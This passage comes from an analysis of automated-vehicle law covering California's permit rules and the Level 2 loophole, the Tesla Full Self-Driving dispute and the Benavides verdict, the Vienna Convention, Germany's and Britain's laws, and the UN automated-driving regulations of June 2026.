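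That speed suggests that lack of attention was the main obstacle for most of the decade. Exemptions probably made this worse, because the agency could offer them to applicants instead of changing the rule. On the evidence, the old equipment rules delayed some unusual vehicles and may have discouraged others, but they did not stop driverless taxis, because companies could use ordinary cars. The loss so far looks modest, but it would grow quickly if companies were ready to build the unusual vehicles by the hundred thousand and still had to apply for exemptions for 2,500 at a time.

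The lack of a driving test is more plausibly path-dependent, even though no old rule prevents one. NHTSA developed its method for equipment. The agency publishes a repeatable test, the manufacturer certifies compliance, and the agency checks. It now intends to apply the same method to driving software, as Borson and Xu would have predicted, and stresses that its new standards will meet the statute's strict objectivity requirement. A regulator starting from scratch might instead review a developer's safety case before allowing the car on the road, as the new United Nations regulation on automated driving provides.

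The American method lets a manufacturer find out in advance whether its car passes, and it prevents an official from refusing the car on a hunch. These advantages depend on tests that a computer cannot memorize. In 2018 NHTSA raised the difficulty of designing such tests but did not yet have an answer. If none is found, the agency cannot adopt the other method on its own, because the statute requires objective standards and self-certification. Congress would have to amend the statute, and the safety-case provision in the 2026 SELF DRIVE bill would be a first step in that direction.

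## California's rules for supervised and driverless cars

Because there is no federal driving test for automated cars, states decide which ones to allow on their roads, and California has the most detailed rules. A 2012 statute required the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to regulate autonomous vehicles. The DMV requires permits for driving systems at SAE Level 3 and above but not at Level 2, where the driver has to watch the road. A company can therefore avoid the state's safety checks by declaring that its customers are supervising.

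### The permits

A company that wants to run driverless taxis needs three DMV permits, one after another. The first, for drivered testing, requires a trained test driver who sits behind the wheel, watches the road and can take over at once. California DMV's *Express Terms*, the department's 2026 revision of its testing rules, bars anyone with a drink-driving conviction in the past ten years from this job and requires the company to show that it can pay $5 million in damages. The second permit allows testing with nobody in the driver's seat. The third, for deployment, lets the company sell its cars or charge for rides.

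According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (28 April 2026), a company must now complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. Covington calculates that this adds up to at least 100,000 miles before a car can carry paying passengers without a driver. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* allows deployment after 50,000 miles of testing with a driver if the car will always have someone in the driver's seat.

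The 50,000-mile threshold equals about four years of driving for a typical American. Someone dies on American roads roughly once every 80 million miles, so driving 50,000 miles can reveal frequent mistakes but not how often a car would kill someone. The department therefore has to rely more on the safety case, which it made compulsory in April 2026. Companies must describe their evidence on 14 subjects, including cybersecurity, remote operations and the handling of misuse, and the department decides whether the application is sufficient. Covington notes that the rules do not define the "unreasonable risk" that would justify refusing a permit. California's officials therefore exercise a kind of judgment that the federal statute does not allow NHTSA to exercise.

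### What Level 2 leaves out

The 2012 statute applies to technology that can drive without a human actively controlling or monitoring it, and the regulations exclude systems that only assist a driver. At the time, driver assistance meant features such as adaptive cruise control, and requiring a permit for each would have been burdensome and achieved little.

Level 2 systems have since become much more capable. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, writes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that a system may turn at junctions, stop at red lights and be hard to tell from a robotaxi in practice, yet it remains at Level 2 if the manufacturer says that a human supervisor is responsible for safety. He calls this the "Level 2 loophole".

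The threshold can put the lighter burden on the system that does the harder driving. In 2023 Mercedes-Benz needed a deployment permit for a Level 3 system that drove only in slow traffic on certain motorways. Tesla needed none for Full Self-Driving, which steers through city streets and which Tesla classed as Level 2. There was a reason to treat the systems differently, since only the Mercedes driver could look away from the road, but the state examined only the Mercedes system.

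The same person behind the same wheel can also fall under very different rules:

| | Customer using a Level 2 system | Test driver in a Level 4 prototype | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who watches the road | The customer | The test driver | The software |
| State permit for the system | None | Drivered testing | Deployment |
| Training the state requires | Ordinary licence | Company course and state permit | None for passengers |
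| Safety case | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who answers for a traffic violation | The customer | The test driver, and the company may receive a notice | The company, since July 2026 |

Koopman raises the possibility that a company could remove the driving controls, have one remote worker watch ten cars at once, and still argue that the cars are Level 2 because a human is supervising. He would regulate any vehicle with a remote connection that can influence its motion as an autonomous vehicle, whatever level the company claims. An earlier proposal, *Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* (2021), would separate ordinary cruise-control features from test platforms and require test platforms to follow J3018, an SAE standard for safe testing on public roads.

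### The dispute over Full Self-Driving

Uber had already argued in California that a supervised prototype is not an autonomous vehicle. In December 2016 it tested cars in San Francisco without a permit, arguing that it did not need one because the cars could not drive without a person monitoring them. The DMV revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber later obtained a permit.

Tesla began releasing a beta version of Full Self-Driving to selected customers in 2020. It told the California DMV in a letter that the software was a Level 2 driver assistance feature. *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?* (Widen and Koopman, 2021) argued that the software qualified as Level 3 or 4 technology because of what Tesla had designed it to do, and that the Level 2 label spared Tesla the state's oversight. If they were right, Tesla was breaking California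 law by letting customers test the software on public roads. Widen and Koopman wanted Tesla and the DMV to work together to qualify those customers as test drivers.

In *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2021) reached a similar conclusion with a more careful argument. He distinguishes a system's functional level, which is what its developer assumes it can do now, from its aspirational level, which is what the developer hopes it will eventually do. The SAE scale can blur the two. Full Self-Driving was functionally a driver assistance system, since it clearly needed an attentive driver. Its aspirational level was higher, as its name suggested, and Tesla was using the beta release to get there.

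Smith then argues from the statute's purpose. The legislature wrote rules for testing autonomous vehicles with a driver, so it must have meant to cover systems that are not yet safe without one. Otherwise those rules would apply to nothing. The statute also lets manufacturers designate test drivers, who could include customers. Later editions of J3016 support his reading, since under them a prototype keeps its automation level even with a test driver, but in 2021 California's rules referred to an edition without that passage.

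Tesla's best argument is that a system that cannot drive safely without monitoring lacks the "capability" to drive without monitoring. Smith replies that Full Self-Driving can drive unmonitored but cannot do so safely, much as some children can make a car move. That reasoning would also cover a basic lane-centring system, which can drive unmonitored for a while. His appeal to Tesla's purpose is stronger, but it requires officials to establish what a company intends, and companies can tailor their statements to the regulator.

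The DMV at first accepted Tesla's classification. In January 2022 it told the company that it was reconsidering, citing videos of dangerous driving and federal investigations. It changed the definition in its 2026 rules instead of reclassifying the software. The definition now covers a vehicle whose technology is "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at Level 3, 4 or 5, which is close to Smith's aspirational level. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department may classify a vehicle using the manufacturer's demonstrations, reports from other agencies and media sources, so the company's own label is no longer decisive.

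As written, the new definition could include Full Self-Driving, but the rules keep the exclusion for systems that need constant human monitoring, and Tesla could rely on that. If the department did apply the definition to Tesla, it would have to decide what to do about the many customers who already use the software. The rules treat sale to the public as deployment, so Tesla would need to complete testing and get a deployment permit for a product it had been selling for years. A regulator that waits until a product is popular makes its own rules harder to enforce. This is a form of path dependence, though here Tesla's choice of label did as much to create it as the text of the law.

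California had more success regulating the names of driver-assistance systems. In 2022 the DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". An administrative law judge found against Tesla in 2025 and proposed suspending its licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. The DMV gave Tesla time to change its marketing, and Tesla avoided the suspension in February 2026 after it stopped using "Autopilot" to advertise its cars in California. As of October 2026, the American product was still called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", while the European one had become "Tesla Assisted Driving" (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). The case improved what buyers are told about the system but did not require Tesla to get a permit for it.

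### How well people supervise

Leaving Level 2 safety to the driver makes sense only if drivers can supervise the car, and there is good evidence that many cannot do so for long. Koopman cites research on boring tasks going back to about 1950. Drivers will be ready to brake at every stop sign if their car stops at only half of them, but hardly anyone will be ready when a car misses one after stopping at 999 in a row. A driver whose attention has wandered may need tens of seconds to understand what is happening on the road, while an uneventful trip can turn into a fatal crash in under ten seconds.

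In 2018, researchers at Volvo Cars led by Trent Victor had drivers supervise a highly reliable system on a test track for 30 minutes while following another car. The car in front then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the system would not avoid. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits, yet 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) crashed while looking straight at the object. They seem to have expected the car to avoid it. A rule or warning light based only on where a driver is looking would have treated these drivers as attentive.

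Drivers can also become less attentive as they get used to driver assistance. In a 2020 study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, 20 people drove test cars for a month, ten of them in a Volvo that could both steer and control its speed. By the end of the month, those ten were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. In 2024 the Insurance Institute published a study of 14 people who together drove a Tesla for about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received more than 3,800 attention reminders. They learned to respond promptly to the reminders and did other things in between.

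These studies are small, and crashes can be more or less likely on a test track than on a real road. None of the studies shows that Level 2 driving is more dangerous overall than ordinary driving, in which people also look at their phones. But they do undermine the assumption behind the legal threshold. California requires training and a clean driving record for professionals who supervise prototypes, but not for customers who do the same job in their own cars.

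### The Benavides verdict

When such a driver fails, courts can still hold the manufacturer responsible. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

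The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let Autopilot run on a road it was not designed for and had done too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports awards of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, a total of $242.6 million. The first two sums are Tesla's share of about $129 million in compensatory damages.

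Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's brief, summarised in its *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), objects to a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". Florida's attorney general, with Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to reverse the verdict or, failing that, to cap punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The cap would reduce the award only if it were based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which would set it at about $128 million. Three times the full $129 million is far more than the jury awarded in punitive damages. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

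McGee, who had stopped watching the road, was not a scapegoat in Elish's sense, and the jury gave him two thirds of the blame. But it rejected the idea that Tesla's responsibility for how people would use the product ended once the driver was responsible for supervising it. If the verdict survives, manufacturers will have a financial reason to monitor drivers properly and restrict their systems to suitable roads, even where no regulator requires it. Liability is a slow way to regulate, though. The trial came more than six years after the crash, and the appeal could still overturn the verdict.

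### Crash reports

Federal crash reporting avoids much of the trouble with the Level 3 threshold because it starts at Level 2. Since 2021 NHTSA has required manufacturers to report crashes in which a Level 2 system or an automated driving system was in use shortly before impact. The order covers the more serious Level 2 crashes, such as those that kill someone or set off an airbag, and extends to minor collisions for automated driving systems. NHTSA revised the order in June 2025, and Covington described it as still in force in spring 2026.

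The crash counts reported under NHTSA's order are hard to interpret. A carmaker whose vehicles send crash data home automatically will report more crashes than one that learns of them from complaints. The order also does not collect the miles that Level 2 customers drive, so the counts cannot give a crash rate. California requires its permit holders to send the DMV their federal crash reports and, each month, the number of miles they tested in autonomous mode. If NHTSA withdraws its order, California's reporting duty will continue on the June 2025 terms. A Level 2 system has no permit, so the state receives neither crash reports nor mileage for it.

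### A traffic offence with nobody to ticket

California's traffic laws were written for cars with a driver whom the police could stop. An officer writes a ticket for a moving violation to a person, who signs a promise to appear in court. In September 2025, an officer in San Bruno saw a Waymo taxi make an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. The car-news site AutoSpies, which reported the incident, notes that officers could cite driverless cars only for parking violations. Waymo faced no immediate penalty comparable to the fine a human driver could have received for the same turn.

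The legislature had already passed a remedy, Assembly Bill 1777, in 2024. From 1 July 2026, an officer who sees an autonomous vehicle break a traffic law may issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. The officer records the alleged violation, the time, the place and the licence plate, and confirms that the software was driving. If the officer has stopped the car, the officer puts the notice where the registration papers are kept. The manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving looked dangerous.

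The notice carries no fine, although Rodriguez (2026), in *Driverless cars can now get citations*, described the change much as the public would, as a traffic ticket for a company. Instead, the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit. This may well be a better sanction for software than a fine of a few hundred dollars because, unlike one driver's mistake, a programming error may recur in every car in a fleet until someone corrects it. The sanction depends on the department's willingness to act, since a company can ignore notices that have no consequences. The state has since added fines for one type of violation. Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reported in October that the penalty applies when a vehicle blocks responders for more than 30 minutes.

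California closed this gap fairly quickly. The DMV published draft rules in April 2025, revised them twice after public comment and adopted them a year later. The notices began less than two years after the legislature acted. Companies had been selling driverless rides in San Francisco since 2022, so the gap affected commercial service for about four years. By comparison, NHTSA took more than ten years just to propose a change to the foot brake rule.

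This problem was easier to fix. Nobody had to invent a test, because a police officer can see an illegal U-turn. Companies didn't have to redesign their cars, and each already had a permit and an address where the state could reach it. Yet a workable answer had existed since 2017, when Texas provided that the owner of an automated driving system counts as the operator under traffic law. California's delay therefore fits Liebowitz and Margolis's test for a real mistake better than most, but it was short, and nobody had built much around the old rule that would have made it hard to change.

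### The other rules of April 2026

The April rules also cover software that changes after the state has approved it. A company must now apply to modify its driverless testing permit before making any of seven changes, including moving to a different SAE level, adding new types of road or new areas, and raising the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. For a car, the company must first complete 25,000 more test miles. This prevents a company from getting a permit for one system and then turning it into another through a software update.

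The step does not apply to the move up from Level 2, the move that matters most to the Tesla dispute. A Level 2 system has no permit to modify, so its developer has to start with the first application. The 50,000 miles must come from testing under a valid permit, so customers' miles in a Level 2 system, however many, do not count. This gives developers some reason to enter the permit system early.

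Some of the old reporting rules also depended on a human driver. Companies used to report each "disengagement", when the software stopped driving, often because the test driver took over. The DMV dropped this measure because it mixed real failures with cautious or routine interventions, and the typical disengagement cannot happen in a car with nobody at the wheel. Companies now report system failures that make a test driver take over. For driverless cars, they report each time a car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to drive it away. The DMV solved a similar problem for trucks with a clause that makes them subject to roadside inspections "notwithstanding the term 'driver'".

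Local officials can now order driverless cars out of an emergency area, and companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes. They must also have someone answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Most of these provisions replace instructions that an officer could once have given the driver in person.

The rules also ended the ban on testing heavy driverless trucks. In 2023 Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have kept such trucks off the roads (Mishra, 2026). As Pierson would have predicted, the old restriction has defenders. The Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, sued in August 2026 to have the new rules repealed. Popa (2026) reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that Aurora and Kodiak received the first test permits days later.

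The DMV can now also restrict a company's operations by place, speed, weather or type of road without suspending its whole permit. On 17 November 2026 it barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo linked the order to encounters in construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*). The order did not apply to a Tesla driving itself through the same roadworks under its owner's supervision, because Tesla's software has no permit for the department to restrict.

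## British and United Nations rules written for driverless vehicles

Most European governments had signed a treaty requiring every vehicle to have a driver, so they could not simply issue permits for driverless cars as California did. They amended the treaty, and Germany and Britain created new legal roles for the people and companies that take the driver's place. In June 2026 a United Nations forum added technical rules for the driving software.

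### The treaty that required a driver

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic sets common traffic rules so that a motorist from one member country can drive in another. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times, and the convention defines a driver as a person. No single agency can reinterpret that definition for all member countries, whereas NHTSA was able to reinterpret the word "driver" in a letter to Google.

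The members instead amended the convention. Since March 2016 it has accepted systems that influence the driving if they meet UN vehicle regulations or if the driver can override them or switch them off. This removed doubts about driver assistance, but every vehicle still needed a driver. Article 34 bis, in force since July 2022, treats that requirement as satisfied while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with the country's technical regulations, any applicable international rules, and the country's law on operating such vehicles.

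Article 34 bis does not make the software a driver or set a standard for it. It also applies only within the territory of the country whose rules the vehicle meets. The convention lets human motorists drive abroad, but a driverless lorry that is legal in Germany gains no right to cross into France. The territorial limit probably made agreement easier, because each country can allow driverless vehicles at its own pace without breaking the treaty.

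### Germany's two laws

Germany's 2017 law relieved the driver of some work, and its 2021 law removed the driver altogether.

Under the 2017 amendments to the Road Traffic Act, a driver may look away from the road while an automated system drives but must stay alert enough to take over. The driver must resume control without delay when the system signals a takeover request or when obvious circumstances show that it can no longer work as intended. Whoever switches the system on is still legally the driver. The duty to notice obvious circumstances is awkward because a driver who is allowed to look away can easily miss what would be obvious to someone watching the road.

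The 2021 law allows driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. It requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely or approve a manoeuvre when the software is stuck. The supervisor does not have to watch constantly, and the vehicle must be able to reach a safe stop without help. The law took effect a year before Article 34 bis, and having a person in this role made the law easier to reconcile with a treaty that still required a driver.

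### The roles in the British Act

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* came out of four years of joint work by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, both official law-reform bodies. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), the commissions held three rounds of consultation and made 75 recommendations in January 2022. The Act became law in May 2024 and covers Great Britain but not Northern Ireland.

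A vehicle satisfies the Act's self-driving test if its maker intends one of its features to let it travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously when equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". It travels safely if it meets an acceptably safe standard, and legally if the risk of it committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. The transport secretary applies the test for particular places and circumstances, so a car can pass for motorways but not for towns.

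The test draws a line similar to the one between SAE Levels 2 and 3, although the Act does not mention the levels, and the government decides which vehicles are above the line. Because the test refers to monitoring by any individual, a company cannot pass it by moving the person who watches the road to a remote office, a tactic that worried Koopman. But a manufacturer can avoid the test by never applying for authorisation. Its car then counts as driver assistance and its customers remain liable for the driving, so Britain keeps a version of California's Level 2 gap.

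For each approved feature, the authorisation must specify whether it needs a "user-in-charge", meaning a person in the car who could take control but is not doing so. The Act and an earlier insurance statute divide the driver's old responsibilities among four parties:

| Role | Who fills it | Main responsibility | If they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | A company, such as the carmaker or software developer | How the vehicle drives, for as long as its authorisation lasts | Penalties, orders to correct or compensate, loss of authorisation |
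| User-in-charge | A licensed, sober and awake person in the driving seat | Taking over on request, and duties such as tolls, loads and children's seat belts | Prosecution |
| Licensed no-user-in-charge operator | A company that oversees journeys with no such person | Detecting and dealing with problems on the journey | Penalties, loss of licence |
| Insurer | The vehicle's motor insurer | Compensating victims when the car causes a crash while driving itself | Victims can sue |

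The self-driving entity must be of good repute and have enough money to keep the software up to date and pay penalties. It must also be truthful with its regulator. A person who withholds or falsifies safety information can go to prison for up to 14 years if doing so hid a danger that then killed or seriously injured someone. Parliament probably made the penalty so heavy because regulators depend on companies for most of what they know about driving software.

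The operator keeps track of its vehicles, maintains them and helps when something goes wrong, much as a bus company does. In *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), the Department for Transport expects some operators to employ remote staff who identify an object or suggest a path, while the software keeps final responsibility for the driving. It is a crime to use a vehicle on the road without either a person in a position to control it or a licensed operator overseeing an authorised feature. If the vehicle kills someone, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

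The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 had already changed civil liability. The insurer compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault. The person in the driving seat can also claim for injuries. Naibel Benavides's family waited more than six years for a jury to divide the blame between Tesla and its customer. Under the British rule, the family would have received compensation before the insurer and the manufacturer argued over blame.

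### A speeding car before, during and after a handover

Suppose Anna is the user-in-charge of an authorised car on a motorway. Roadworks lower the limit from 70 miles an hour to 50, but the software fails to detect the sign and the car continues at 62.

Anna has committed no offence, because the Act exempts a user-in-charge from offences that arise from the way the vehicle drives. If the police prosecute her, she must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time, most likely from the car's record of when the feature was on. The car has committed a "traffic infraction", which the Act defines as anything that would be an offence if an individual were in control, assuming nobody can prove what that individual was thinking. Speeding fits this definition because a prosecutor never has to show that a driver knew the speed. The transport secretary can order the self-driving entity to correct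 the fault or pay a penalty, and can suspend the authorisation.

Half a minute later, the car detects that it cannot handle the roadworks and issues a "transition demand" for Anna to take control within a set period. If that period is ten seconds, Anna keeps her immunity for all ten, and the car must go on driving safely and legally in the meantime. If she takes the wheel after four seconds, at 62 miles an hour, she becomes an ordinary driver. The Act still protects her from the consequences of the speed the car was already doing, provided she reacts as a careful and competent driver would. Braking promptly should be enough, but if she continued at 62 for another minute, she would be responsible for the offence.

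If Anna does not respond, her immunity ends after the ten seconds, and a court can convict her as the driver. This applies only if the demand met the official requirements, including that a user with a disability could perceive it. The car must also deal safely with a user who fails to respond, and if it breaches that requirement by staying at 62, Anna's immunity returns. She only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

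The hardest case is one where the car slows down gently, as it should. Braking from 62 to 50 mph at two metres per second squared takes almost three seconds. During that time the car is still speeding and Anna has lost her immunity, yet the car has arguably breached nothing. The Department for Transport notes that a driver who ignores a proper request is responsible for the outcome. But under the Act, the car's behaviour does not count as Anna's unless she in fact brought it about, so her lawyer could dispute her responsibility. Prosecutors are unlikely to pursue three seconds of speeding, but the same question would matter a great deal if the car hit a road worker.

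These provisions address the moral crumple zone. A company gains nothing by handing over the car a second before impact, because the user stays immune until the transition period ends and is not liable afterwards for what a careful driver could not have avoided. But this protection depends on the length of the period, which the Act does not set. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping, an older rule for a single type of Level 3 system, requires at least ten seconds. In December 2025 the Department for Transport was still asking whether Britain should set a specific length and how quickly people can safely resume driving. If some drivers need tens of seconds to understand the road again, as Koopman's evidence suggests, a ten-second period will leave them responsible for a car they cannot yet drive properly.

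### Putting the Act into force

No one can be in Anna's position yet. Parliament wrote few of the rules itself and gave ministers powers to make the rest, so the law firm Shoosmiths, in *Automated Vehicles Act*, called the statute "light on detail". The government plans to have the whole scheme running in the second half of 2027. It cannot authorise any vehicle before then unless both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles.

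The department published a draft of that statement on 17 June 2026 in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), which closed in September. Under the draft's ten principles, self-driving vehicles should, for example, obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, behave predictably, interact safely with emergency services and operate only within their limits. The minimum standard is the safety of a "careful and competent" human driver. This is safer than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

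Some respondents had asked for a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department replied that this would need far more data than early fleets can supply. Britain's road death rate, about five for every billion vehicle miles, supports this. A pilot fleet of 100 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would drive five million miles annually, and at the average human rate it would cause one death in 40 years. Less serious crashes are more common and would produce usable figures sooner, but the department found police records of them unreliable in some areas.

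The drawback is that officials will have to judge behaviour, and people disagree about what careful driving looks like. Participants in the department's research found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. The evidence from abroad is encouraging but comes mostly from one company. The consultation cites a Waymo study of 56.7 million driverless miles in the United States, which found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee was unconvinced that such results would carry over to London's complex streets. The draft's tenth principle partly addresses this doubt by calling for comparisons with British drivers on comparable roads.

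Limits on marketing will take effect before the main scheme. From 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), companies may not use words such as "self-driving", "driverless", "autonomous" or "drive itself" to market a car to the British public unless the government has recognised it as able to drive itself. They may still describe a single feature as "autonomous emergency braking". A wider offence covers business communications likely to make people think that an unrecognised car can safely drive itself, even if they avoid the listed words. The wording of a name like "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" would seem to break the rule. British enforcement officers will have a list of restricted words to work from, whereas California needed more than three years of litigation to stop Tesla from advertising with the name "Autopilot".

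Permits for passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026, and the government opened applications for driverless pilots a week later. London's first robotaxis did not use these permits. Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that Uber and the British developer Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September in cars that Transport for London had licensed as private hire vehicles, the category for ordinary minicabs. That licence requires a driver in the seat who is ready to intervene and legally responsible for the journey. No operator in London had completed the first stage of the new permit process. The cars still carried licensed drivers on 1 November, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

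Uber and Wayve fitted their service to the established rules, as David's account of the typewriter would predict. The new permit needs the consent of Transport for London, which as of October had not published its guidance or said when it would. A company that wants to start now will naturally choose the licence that officials already know how to issue. Wayve may also want a person in the seat for safety while its software improves, in which case the old rule hardly restricts the company.

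### Whether Britain legislated too early

The scheme will start in full almost nine years after the Law Commissions' first consultation in November 2018. In July 2024 the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) thought self-driving cars would probably be on British roads by 2026. Starting early has not put Britain ahead. Driverless robotaxis were operating in several American and Chinese cities by October 2026, but the London committee reported that none had yet launched in Europe, five years after Germany's law allowed them. Companies evidently also care about things other than the law, such as engineering talent, investors and wide streets.

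Legislating early had a political advantage. Lewis Silkin noted that the bill passed with relatively little controversy. No manufacturer had a fleet of privately owned self-driving cars to defend, and no regulator faced California's problem with Tesla's existing customers.

Leaving the detail to later regulations reduces the risk of guessing wrong when writing rules early, because a minister can change a regulation more easily than Parliament can change an Act. Ministers can also amend older traffic statutes to clarify how they apply to a user-in-charge. But the delay makes planning harder for everyone involved. A carmaker does not know how long a handover must last or how large a penalty could be, and Parliament approved a transfer of criminal liability without knowing the length of the handover on which it depends. On balance, the choice seems reasonable for the technical detail, which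 will change with experience, but harder to defend for the handover period, since drivers will need a figure they can rely on.

The categories are set out in the Act, so replacing them would take another Act. Some may last longer than others. Having one company answer for the driving should work for any kind of vehicle, but the user-in-charge is useful only as long as manufacturers build cars that need a human backup. Some writers have proposed copying these roles for AI agents.

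### The United Nations regulations of June 2026

British officials also rely on rules they negotiate with other countries. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a body of the UN Economic Commission for Europe, adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. It adopted two because countries check cars in different ways. The UN Regulation is for countries that approve a vehicle type before sale and recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation, which has similar content, is open to countries outside that system, including the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

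Older UN regulations typically describe a test and a result, while the new ones require a manufacturer to justify its whole approach. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the main elements. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of documented procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the product's life. It must test the software in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and present the results in a safety case. After the cars go on sale, it must monitor them and report on their performance. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* adds that auditors will check the management system, that manufacturers must show their simulations are credible, and that each vehicle must store safety data.

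The two regulations treat handover requests differently. The lane-keeping regulation requires that drivers get at least ten seconds to take over, which an engineer can check with a stopwatch. When the Department for Transport described the new regulation, the draft set no minimum, and the manufacturer had to justify its chosen time in the safety case. A manufacturer might argue that eight seconds is enough for users to take over safely at the speeds the system allows, and offer a simulator study as evidence. The reviewer would then have to check whether the study included older drivers and people who had stopped paying attention after months of using the system.

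This method avoids the weakness that NHTSA saw in its hypothetical test course, which software could learn to pass. Emissions testing had the same weakness. American regulators revealed in 2015 that Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the official test and cut their pollution only while it lasted. A manufacturer that has to explain how its software behaves across thousands of situations, and then report what happens on the road, cannot rely on preparing for one known test.

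The regulation was expected to take effect in about a month according to UN News, but in early 2027 according to the British consultation. The later date fits the UN Regulation better, because member countries normally have six months to object to a new one. The American delegation said in January that it would publish the draft global text for public comment. The United States would have difficulty adopting that text as a binding standard without help from Congress, because the statute requires objective tests.

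### Who checks the safety case

With a safety case, the hard part is judging an argument rather than designing a test, and an official can judge it badly. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft with an independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers, largely because most of those involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe.

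People can easily make a similar assumption about software that has driven millions of miles without a serious crash. The reviewer may also have less expertise than the company, and will almost certainly have less data. During the negotiations in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's requirements on the competence of approval authorities also applied to countries that only receive approvals from others. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the British delegate answered that they applied only to the authority that grants the approval. Mutual recognition normally works this way, and it saves manufacturers from repeating the process in dozens of countries. But it also lets a manufacturer look for the most lenient competent authority, and every country that recognises the approval depends on how well that authority did its work.

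In Britain, a car with UN approval will still need authorisation under the 2024 Act. But the government intends the Vehicle Certification Agency to handle both approval and authorisation, so it could overlook the same flaw twice. The checks after a car goes on sale are more independent. The transport secretary must publish a yearly report on how authorised vehicles perform, and a separate team of inspectors will investigate incidents without assigning blame, as other inspectors already do for aircraft and trains.

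Monitoring vehicles in use is therefore the most important part of the new system, because it can expose a weak safety case before many people have relied on it. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the world federation of motoring clubs, took a similar view and called the regulations a beginning that regulators should refine as evidence accumulates. It also argued that responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is driving. The British Act departs from that principle when a user lets the handover period expire.

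### Removing the driver from older UN rules

New regulations for driving software would not help a car without a steering wheel if dozens of older rules still assumed one. The UN forum therefore had expert groups check its existing regulations for such assumptions while others negotiated the new text. By June 2026 the expert groups had submitted 92 proposed amendments to 88 regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The forum adopted amendments to about 90 regulations at the same session as the new rules. These amendments cover vehicles without conventional controls.

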